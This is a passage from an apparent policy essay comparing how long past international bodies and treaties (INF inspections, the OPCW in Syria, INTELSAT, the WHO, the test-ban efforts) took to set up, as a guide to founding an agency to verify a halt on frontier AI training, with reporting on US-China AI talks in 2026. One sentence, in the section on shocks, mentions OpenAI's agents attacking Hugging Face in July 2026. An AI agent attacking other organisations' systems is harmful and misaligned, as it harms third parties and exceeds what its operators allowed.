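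The United States had no agency to inspect Soviet missile sites when Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Seven weeks later the Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, which borrowed missile specialists and Russian speakers from the armed forces and rehearsed at American bases in the spring. In July and August 1988 its teams visited more than a hundred Soviet sites and compared the missiles they found with the Soviet government's lists.

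The treaty also let each side station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. American inspectors lived near the plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

But the treaty had taken six years to negotiate. Formal talks began in November 1981, when Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it had already deployed hundreds and the Americans had not yet deployed theirs. Its negotiators walked out in November 1983 as American missiles began arriving in West Germany. Talks resumed in 1985 but stalled because the Soviet Union also wanted limits on Reagan's planned missile defenses. Gorbachev dropped this condition in February 1987, and the two sides signed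 the treaty ten months later.

The first inspections began 6 years 7 months after formal talks started. A supporter of shortcuts could fairly argue that most of this time went into getting the two leaders to want the same thing, and that an AI deal would go faster if both governments were already frightened. The American agency's example also suggests that a rich government can assemble an inspectorate in months when it can borrow people who already know the subject.

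However, the inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. They were looking for missiles longer than a bus, which they could count. Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory could perhaps count chips in a similar way, but they would not learn what the chips later computed. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither risked much if the inspectors missed a few missiles.

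### Syria, 2013

Another shortcut is to give a new task to an existing organization. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. On 14 September, the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed in Geneva on a framework for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. It gave Syria a week to list its stocks and called for inspectors to have access to any site.

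Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention that same day. The treaty would normally have bound it 30 days later, but Syria declared it would apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime. The convention has no rule on provisional application, but its members accepted the declaration. On 27 September the OPCW's council adopted a timetable for the work, and hours later the Security Council made it binding.

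The inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, nearly two weeks before the treaty entered into force for Syria. By the end of the month, Syria had put all its declared production equipment out of use under their supervision. The last of its roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, after several missed deadlines.

The OPCW could respond this quickly because it had been inspecting chemical sites for 16 years. The 17 days cover only the time it took to send already trained inspectors to a new country.

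Syria's government also had strong reasons to agree. It feared American airstrikes, and Russia, its main ally, had designed the deal with Washington. But it did not give up everything. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

Governments could not use this shortcut for AI today because no data-center inspectorate exists, but they could prepare by founding a more modest body first. For instance, if the institution that Norway and Finland want employed people who knew how to inspect data centers, the major powers could later authorize them to enforce a halt. That is probably the best argument for starting an AI agency before governments are ready to impose a halt.

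Governments could also apply a new AI treaty provisionally, avoiding the long waits for ratification that delayed the WHO and the OPCW. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for 47 years from January 1948. But a state can usually stop applying a treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Each government must also work within its existing laws, so a US president might still need Congress to act before he could make a private company admit foreign inspectors.

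### INTELSAT and other interim arrangements

Founders can also start under temporary rules and negotiate the permanent ones later. In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and wanted one worldwide network. Western governments were not ready to decide who would control it permanently, so they wrote interim agreements for a body that became known as INTELSAT. The agreements opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day, because governments could join just by signing.

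INTELSAT's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965 and began carrying paid traffic across the Atlantic in June, ten months after the signing. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the satellite before the agreements existed.

Comsat also held about 61 percent of the votes at the start. Other governments accepted this partly because the interim agreements promised them a conference on permanent terms. The conference opened in 1969 and took more than two years to finish. The permanent agreements reduced American control and entered into force in February 1973, eight and a half years after the interim ones. The Soviet Union never joined under the interim rules and helped found a rival network.

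The United States and the Soviet Union also used an interim agreement for nuclear weapons. In May 1972 they agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a permanent agreement. The interim agreement needed only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, rather than two-thirds of the Senate. Congress approved it, and the freeze took effect in October. The two sides checked on each other by satellite and sent no inspectors.

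Washington and Beijing could similarly freeze the largest training runs for, say, two years while they worked on a treaty. Satellites can help find large data centers but cannot show what those centers are computing, so the two governments would need people or equipment on site much earlier in the process than under the 1972 agreement. An interim body could begin that work before a treaty was in force, as the WHO's Interim Commission did with cholera, or at least train inspectors, as the OPCW's Preparatory Commission did.

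| Case | Starting event | First operation | Time | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq commission | Resolution 687, April 1991 | first inspection, May 1991 | 6 weeks | IAEA inspectors, experts lent by governments |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | Council approval, May 1993 | first indictment, November 1994 | 17 months | no staff or courtroom |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | signature, December 1987 | first inspections, July 1988 | just under 7 months | a text from six years of diplomacy |
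| OPCW in Syria | US–Russian framework, September 2013 | inspectors in Damascus, October 2013 | 17 days | a trained inspectorate and its treaty |
| INTELSAT | interim agreements, August 1964 | commercial service, June 1965 | 10 months | a satellite on order |

Iraq and Syria are the fastest cases, and both admitted inspectors because they feared something worse if they refused. An AI halt would most resemble the only case in which two equals inspected each other, which followed the longest negotiations.

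### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). The two governments held the first session that September, shortly before Xi came to Washington (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Biden administration had held one similar meeting with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

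At the end of Xi's visit, on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. American statements use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement has nearly the same wording but uses "AI" (both texts are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

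Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other. The channel's scope and operation were still unclear two months later, in November, when The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as a mechanism that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore, which is weaker than the September statements.

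Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the American side of the talks, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech he warned against illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could help inspectors later, but each country would still test its own models.

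### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Their accounts overlap only partly. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Chinese account did not mention American chip restrictions.

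Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

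Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action, but the two governments have not explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not said which operations count as major.

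Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create joint guardrails, "the two of us". He did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A day earlier Trump had repeated his objection to global rules, telling the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen. He called AI almost completely good but said it had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it. These statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by a large international body but not to a private bargain with Xi. If so, a deal between two powers fits his position best and a UN agency fits it worst.

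Not all American politicians agree with him. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and could not wait until 2027 to do so. A president who wanted a halt would therefore have some support in Congress, though Trump has shown no interest in one.

The Security Council looks less promising, even though three of its permanent members issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders also promised to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. In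 1999 the Council's tribunal for Yugoslavia charged a sitting president, Slobodan Milošević, so the same governments would probably be wary of creating another strong international body today.

### The chip controls of the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced American AI chips. Earlier controls restricted sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centers abroad. The new rules are meant to close that gap. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, The Straits Times reported.

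Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was building its own supply. Trump said he would prefer to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but acknowledged that China would then make its own.

The United States could later offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Until then, the controls may make inspections harder to agree on, because a Chinese company that has evaded them has good reason to hide its computing power, and Beijing could suspect that American inspectors had come to enforce them.

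### How far this is from a mandate to inspect

The framework for Syria named the weapons to be eliminated, set deadlines and gave inspectors access to the sites. Nothing Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 does any of this. The two governments have not agreed that any kind of AI training should stop, so inspectors would have no rule to enforce. Trump also called for more American data centers at the same press briefing where he announced the guardrails.

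The Cold War hotline is a discouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, but American inspectors first counted missiles at Soviet bases 25 years later, in July 1988. Supporters can point instead to September 1987, when the two governments agreed to open offices in Washington and Moscow to exchange warnings about nuclear risks. The missile treaty followed three months later, and the two sides used these offices to send each other its inspection notices. An AI incident channel with permanent staff could carry inspection notices for data centers, provided the two governments first agreed to inspect them.

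Their next chance to add details was the G20 summit that Trump was to host in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). He and Xi planned to meet there for the fourth time that year, but they also had tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce expiring on 10 January. The wider summit was unlikely to take up global AI rules, because the United States had been narrowing the G20's agenda and had not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*, a Greek summary of Reuters reporting.

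Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the key test was whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. To meet that test, the incident channel would need at least a written list of what each side must report and an office in each capital to receive the reports, though each government would still learn only what the other chose to tell it.

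## Is it procedure or political will that takes the time?

Sceptics doubt that any route could produce a halt agency in time. Some blame procedure, because governments need years to agree on a text and ratify it. Others think the leading AI powers do not want such an agency and may never want one early enough. Past foundings give both groups some support, but in most of them disagreement among the main powers took longer than ratification.

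### Why sceptics expect a long wait

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) argues that technology may often outpace the slow work of setting up a central institution. It cites the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialized countries, which took three years to negotiate and about eight more to enter into force (a little over seven, by the calendar). It also cites trade talks in 1947, when 19 countries took eight months to cut their tariffs by 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut theirs by 38 percent.

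They expect AI to be a hard case. Talks on a new technology tend to go slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know far more than governments do, and AI meets both conditions. While diplomats negotiate, the leading developers can create conditions that a later treaty has to accept. The failure of a prominent institution could also discredit better proposals made later.

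The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks a faster procedure would not help much. He argues that governments are held back by differing interests, which the better institutions researchers keep designing do not resolve. The United States builds most frontier models and could restrict them through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Verification would require the United States and China to show outsiders what they increasingly treat as secret. Better technical methods do not remove that objection, because each government would still suspect the inspectors.

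Leicht also expects governments to change their minds while they negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. After AI became a major political subject, ministers reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the law nearly failed. The same could happen to an AI treaty if talks began with deepfakes and jobs and governments later came to see AI mainly as a weapon. But if governments waited until everyone understood AI, they might start too late.

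He therefore thinks an agreement to prevent the danger is nearly impossible, and expects narrow, hurried deals after something has gone wrong. Writing before Washington and Beijing began their AI dialogue in 2026, he expected the United States to accept little beyond hard bilateral bargaining, which is roughly what Trump has offered since.

If Leicht is right, the founding times of past bodies are too optimistic a guide for a halt agency, because they all come from cases in which enough governments eventually wanted the body to exist.

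### How fast governments can move

The opening example in Leicht's essay also shows how quickly diplomats can work. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan kept building battleships they could hardly afford. Their governments met in Washington in November 1921 and, less than three months later, signed a treaty limiting their navies. The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships are hard to hide.

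The nuclear powers did something similar in 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but they could not agree on how many inspections a year each side would allow to check for underground tests. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they dropped underground tests from the ban, which removed the need for inspections. They finished the treaty in ten days, and it entered into force that October.

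Governments have also agreed quickly on a treaty with inspections. NATO and the Soviet bloc spent more than 15 years in Vienna, from 1973, failing to agree on cuts to their armies in central Europe. They closed those talks in February 1989 and opened new ones in the same city a month later. In November 1990, 22 states signed a treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. The procedure had hardly changed, but Gorbachev had already announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet forces.

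People usually infer political will from whether a treaty goes through quickly or stalls. Political will is therefore a useful explanation only when something other than the treaty shows that a government has changed its mind. In the chemical weapons talks, the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections in 1987, and in 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a reserve stock. Both were signs of such a change. For AI, a comparable sign would be an American or Chinese offer to admit inspectors to its own data centers.

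### The cases side by side

For bodies without a separate adoption date, the table gives the date of signature or decision.

| Body | Starting event | Adoption | Entry into force | First operation | States needed | Inspection powers | Preceding shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | San Francisco conference, April 1945 | July 1946 | April 1948 | September 1947, through its Interim Commission | any 26 UN members | none | Second World War |
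| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1961 at the earliest | 18, including three of five named powers | weak until the 1970s | Hiroshima; Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1953 |
| OPCW | working group, March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 | any 65 | strong | gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq War |
| ICC | Trinidad and Tobago's request, August 1989 | July 1998 | July 2002 | March 2006, first suspect in custody | any 60 | none, but it can prosecute | massacres in Bosnia and Rwanda |
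| INF Treaty inspections | formal talks, November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | both parties | strong | none |
| INTELSAT, interim | American satellite law, 1962 | August 1964 | August 1964 | June 1965 | signatures only | none | none |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test, May 1974 | November 1975 | no treaty | unclear, since the rules stayed secret until 1978 | all seven members | none | India's test |
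| Iraq commission | Iraq's defeat, February 1991 | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 | nine Council votes, no veto | very strong | Gulf War |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | Council decision, February 1993 | May 1993 | May 1993 | November 1994 | nine Council votes, no veto | none, but it could prosecute | war in Bosnia |
| Organization for Mediation | preparatory office, February 2023 | May 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 | any 3 | none | none |
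| WAICO | China's proposal, July 2025 | July 2026 | no announced date | none by November 2026 | not announced | none announced | none |

For five of these cases, we can use the dates to split the time into the wait before serious negotiation, the drafting, and the ratification. Choosing when negotiation became serious takes some judgment. For the IAEA, the starting point used here is the full American draft of March 1955; for the INF Treaty, it is Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to stop linking the missiles to American missile defenses.

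| Body | Wait before serious negotiation | Drafting | Ratification | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 11 months, from April 1945 | 4 months | 1 year 8 months | ratification |
| IAEA | 1 year 3 months, from December 1953 | 1 year 7 months | 9 months | drafting |
| OPCW | about 12 years, from 1968 | 12 years 6 months | 4 years 8 months | drafting, narrowly |
| ICC | 40 years 8 months, from December 1948 | 8 years 11 months | just under 4 years | the wait |
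| INF Treaty | 5 years 3 months, from November 1981 | 10 months | 6 months | the wait |

Ratification was the longest part of the process only for the WHO. For the other four bodies, it took 7 to 31 percent of the time to entry into force, even counting from the later starting dates in the first table, which leave out the early waits for the OPCW and the ICC. A halt agency that skipped ratification, for example by provisional application, would save months or a few years but still face most of the delay.

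Which stage of the IAEA's creation took longest depends on where one starts counting. From the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the wait lasted almost nine years, far longer than the drafting. The OPCW's drafting also included years of waiting, because negotiators kept improving a text that Moscow or Washington was not yet willing to accept. Once the last big American objection was gone, they needed only sixteen months to finish.

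### Shocks, numbers and thresholds

Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second. Of the strong inspection regimes in the table, the one set up fastest, in Iraq, also followed a war. But governments founded INTELSAT and the mediation body without any crisis, and neither changed the global order much. A crisis seems to matter more when states have to give something up.

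Even a disaster may not be enough, since the Baruch Plan failed despite coming after Hiroshima. Chesterman treats the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as evidence that swift action is sometimes possible. Governments negotiated it in nine months, two years after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. He notes that action on climate change has been much slower, although the scientific basis is equally clear. The Norwegian and Finnish call came ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but no formal negotiations had followed by late November.

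Rose and Moser studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when they came from different regions. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* reports that the worldwide trade rounds also grew longer as more countries joined. It lists the 1947 round as having 23 countries and lasting six months. These figures differ slightly from those of Cihon and colleagues, but the trend is the same.

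Trade negotiations may be a poor guide to negotiations on other subjects, because each additional country brings its own tariffs to bargain over. The 61 states that signed the WHO's constitution drafted it in four months, including the experts' work. The INF talks had only two sides but took six years, and seven nuclear suppliers could not agree on full safeguards because France refused. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) looked beyond trade, at 168 multilateral negotiations, and found that their length was related to whether a nonstate actor had made the first proposal.

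Ratification thresholds can delay a treaty considerably if they require particular states to ratify, whether by name or in effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialized countries to account for 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the others could reach this share only with Russia, which did not ratify until November 2004.

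The Paris Agreement on climate change had almost the same rule, except that it counted emissions from every country. The United States and China joined at the same time in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November, less than eleven months after adoption. Agreement between the two largest emitters made a demanding threshold easy to meet. But the treaty also required less, because, as Cihon and colleagues explain, its negotiators left out most binding duties so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval.

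### Inspections and the leading powers

Stricter agreements tend to take longer. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, a statistical study of trade agreements, found that deals with more rules beyond ordinary tariff cuts took longer to negotiate and ratify. The pattern is similar in arms control, where negotiators concluded the 1963 test ban and the 1972 biological weapons treaty quickly once they had left out inspections.

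But inspections do not always add years. The Vienna talks produced a treaty with inspections in 20 months, and the INF negotiators finished theirs ten months after Gorbachev's concession. Agreeing on verification took much longer when one of the leading powers saw it as a threat. Trial inspections of chemical factories reduced that fear, so technical work can sometimes increase political will.

Agreement between the leading powers fits the arms treaties that were concluded quickly better than any other single cause. The ICC was established without such agreement, but an agency to halt AI development would need it.

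Eleven hand-picked cases cannot show how many years each cause adds, because the causes overlap too much. The INF Treaty, for instance, had only two parties, strong inspections and a sudden change in Soviet policy, and we cannot separate their effects on how long it took. The cases can still refute simple claims, such as that every new organization needs a crisis or that large conferences are always slow. Judging by these cases, ratification is also unlikely to be the main obstacle to a strong agency.

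Christol (1978) made a similar comparison in *Satellite Power System (SPS) International Agreements*, a study of orbiting solar power stations for the US Department of Energy. Christol charted five organizations, which had taken between two and seven years to found. The study also charted five space treaties. Four had taken between four and fifteen years, and negotiators had still not agreed on the fifth, on the Moon, after eight. On average, founding an organization took less than half as long as agreeing on a finished treaty.

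But Christol used different endpoints. He counted until entry into force for the IAEA, but only until governments settled or signed the founding texts for the European Space Agency and the maritime satellite organization Inmarsat. Inmarsat's treaty entered into force in 1979 and the space agency's in 1980, although the space agency had been working since 1975. If we count until entry into force for both, Inmarsat took about seven years instead of four, and the space agency about twelve instead of seven.

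Christol also gave political will some of the credit. He wrote that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which set the basic rules for using space, could have taken longer if the United States and the Soviet Union had not pressed for it. He expected countries with space technology to go ahead alone, or with a few partners, if the rest of the world took too long over the rules for solar power.

### The treaties that stalled

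Measuring only the organizations that were eventually founded underestimates the delay, because abandoned attempts have no founding time. The treaty to ban all nuclear tests is probably the most important case to add to reduce this survivorship bias.

Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. The conference worked by consensus, and its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without reaching consensus, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). India had refused to accept the text. Supporters got around the consensus rule by taking the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the text by a vote on 10 September, two years and eight months after formal negotiations began.

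The treaty's ratification requirement then held it up. The treaty can take effect only 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it, all of them members of the Geneva conference with nuclear reactors (Reaching Critical Will, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). India is on the list, so the treaty cannot take effect unless a government that voted against it ratifies it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

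By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties but was still not in force. It lacked ratification by nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had done neither. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. An organization can therefore have the support of nearly every country and still lack its full powers after thirty years.

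The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force. An AI treaty with the same rule could leave inspectors collecting data from outside data centers, unable to enter them until it took effect.

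The attempt to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty failed during negotiation. Members began negotiating a verification protocol in January 1995, and by 2001 their chairman had produced a complete draft. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defenses against biological weapons. Six and a half years of negotiation had not won the support of a government the protocol needed, and the talks never resumed.

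Talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty either. States began discussing them under a UN convention in 2014, and an official group of experts has met annually since 2017. Chesterman describes the group's progress as halting at best, with long arguments over how to define the weapons. The states most able to use these weapons have been the least willing to accept even non-binding limits. The same could easily happen with frontier AI, because the countries with the leading companies would have to stop the most work.

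A treaty with inspections looks less likely once the stalled cases are counted. Since 1946 there have been eight well-known attempts to negotiate inspections on the leading powers' own territory. The Baruch Plan, the first Vienna talks and the biological weapons protocol came to nothing, and the test ban is not in force. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, armies in Europe, long-range nuclear weapons and chemical weapons succeeded. Governments completed all four texts between December 1987 and September 1992, as the Cold War was ending. The main later success, the New START treaty of 2010, reused much of an existing inspection system.

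It is hard to explain a cluster like this by procedure, since diplomats had used much the same procedures for decades, while the favorable period lasted only about five years. The eight attempts are not a random sample, though, and someone could reasonably add others.

### Are universal treaties getting slower?

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, entered into force on 17 January 2026 after nearly two decades of negotiations, according to allAfrica. For most of that time, states were still deciding whether they wanted a treaty and what it should cover. The UN created a working group in 2004, but the formal treaty conference did not open until September 2018. The conference adopted the text in June 2023, and the treaty entered into force two years and seven months later.

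The treaty's members were due to hold their first conference in January 2027. They still had to settle how to pay out some of its funds and share the profits from marine genes, so even the long total ends before some of the treaty's work begins.

The WHO's Pandemic Agreement has moved faster, but it is unfinished. Governments decided to negotiate it in December 2021, while Covid-19 was still spreading, and adopted it by consensus in May 2025, after what WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) describes as more than three years of intensive talks. But they left the hardest part, how countries share samples of dangerous viruses and what vaccines and treatments they get in return, to a later annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt that annex.

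WHO members missed their May 2026 target for finishing the pandemic agreement's annex and gave themselves up to another year. In November, after a ninth round of talks, they reported significant progress and planned three more rounds for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* attributes part of the difficulty to the agreement's main text, which contains no firm duties to share patents and know-how. Countries that wanted such duties are now asking for them in the annex.

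Once governments finish the annex, the Pandemic Agreement will need 60 ratifications (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). The High Seas Treaty took two years to collect 60 after it opened for signature. If governments finish the annex in May 2027 and ratify at the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement will enter into force in mid-2029, about seven and a half years after they decided to negotiate it. The WHO itself took less than three years, though both efforts began during or just after a global disaster.

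The comparison is not quite fair, because the WHO's constitution asked much less of its members. Ratification has not obviously become slower. The ICC took three years and nine months to collect its 60 ratifications, compared with two years for the High Seas Treaty. Sixty is also a smaller share of the UN's 193 members than the 26 of 51 that the WHO required. If there is a slowdown, it is in getting nearly 200 governments to agree on who pays and who benefits.

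An AI treaty that left inspections to a later annex could have the same problem as the Pandemic Agreement. Governments could announce its adoption years before anyone was ready to inspect a data center.

### What negotiators can do while they wait

Drafting can go ahead even if political will may be outside most people's control. In 1976, long before governments were ready to negotiate a full nuclear test ban, an expert group in Geneva began working out how to detect underground explosions. Its seismologists ran large international trials of a detection system. When formal talks started in 1994, negotiators could build the treaty's monitoring network on this work.

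Leicht recommends similar preparation for AI, although he expects no preventive treaty. He wants researchers to write short, separate measures that leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting. He thinks long institutional plans suit a calmer political mood that may not last. He also warns against leaving everything until the crisis, because leaders in a hurry may ignore their experts, as he says they did at Versailles in 1919.

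MIRI agrees that a text should be ready in advance, but it wants a complete agreement, since a company could exploit any gap. Leaders under pressure might accept only part of it. The deadlines for registering large chip clusters, for example, could work as a separate deal between the United States and China. Registration would not stop any training by itself, but it would produce the list of sites that inspectors would later need.

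## Does a halt have to wait for an agency?

Governments can order their own companies to stop training larger models without an international agency. But each might refuse unless it could check that its rivals had stopped too. If governments insist on international inspectors, a halt can't begin until an agency is working, which would probably take a long time, judging by how long past bodies took to set up. If a few governments stopped first, they could build the agency during the pause.

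Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that governments may want inspectors before a halt because a country that held back alone could fall behind a rival that kept going. They think a scare like the Cuban missile crisis could push even rival powers to cooperate fairly quickly, but perhaps only if each could check on the other. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who studied five sets of security agreements and institutions in *Governing dual-use technologies*, similarly expect any international agreement on AI to need effective verification.

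Many campaigners, including Miotti, would rather the halt came before the agency. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose the pause if the labs did not stop quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading lab stopped.

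Governments have tried stopping first with nuclear tests, and for almost three years it worked.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were exploding dozens of nuclear bombs a year, and people around the world were worried about the fallout. In March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and invited the other two to do the same. The United States and Britain continued testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

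Meanwhile, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. In August they recommended a worldwide network of about 170 stations on land and ten ships. The next day, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty negotiations began, provided the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain made a similar offer.

The negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped testing, about ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer. They stopped without a treaty or inspectors, and before anyone had built the network of stations.

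The diplomats in Geneva spent the moratorium trying to design a permanent control organization. They agreed on parts of a treaty but could not agree on the number of inspections. In December 1959 Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later.

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more by early November, including the largest ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks. The moratorium had lasted two years and ten months, and the control organization still did not exist.

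Russia's official list of Soviet tests includes none during the pause. The moratorium ended because a government openly abandoned it, which inspectors could not have prevented. But a test series that large takes months to prepare, and inspectors might have noticed the preparations.

### A ban on the tests that others could detect

The ten days of talks that produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July 1963 followed years of preparation. Eisenhower suggested banning only atmospheric tests in April 1959, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. The United States and Britain presented a complete draft of a partial ban in August 1962. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev accepted the idea of a partial ban three weeks later.

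The treaty has five short articles and created no agency. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect that October.

Each government could check the ban from outside the other's territory. A bomb exploded in the air produces a bright flash, a very low sound that travels for thousands of kilometers, and radioactive dust that the wind carries across borders. In 1949, American aircraft over the Pacific had found dust from the first Soviet bomb. Underwater microphones can pick up explosions at sea from very far away. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first satellites designed to detect nuclear tests in space.

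Underground tests were harder to detect because the rock usually traps the radioactive material and the shaking can resemble a small earthquake. American tests in late 1958 produced weaker seismic signals than the Geneva scientists had expected. A physicist calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such inspections as spying.

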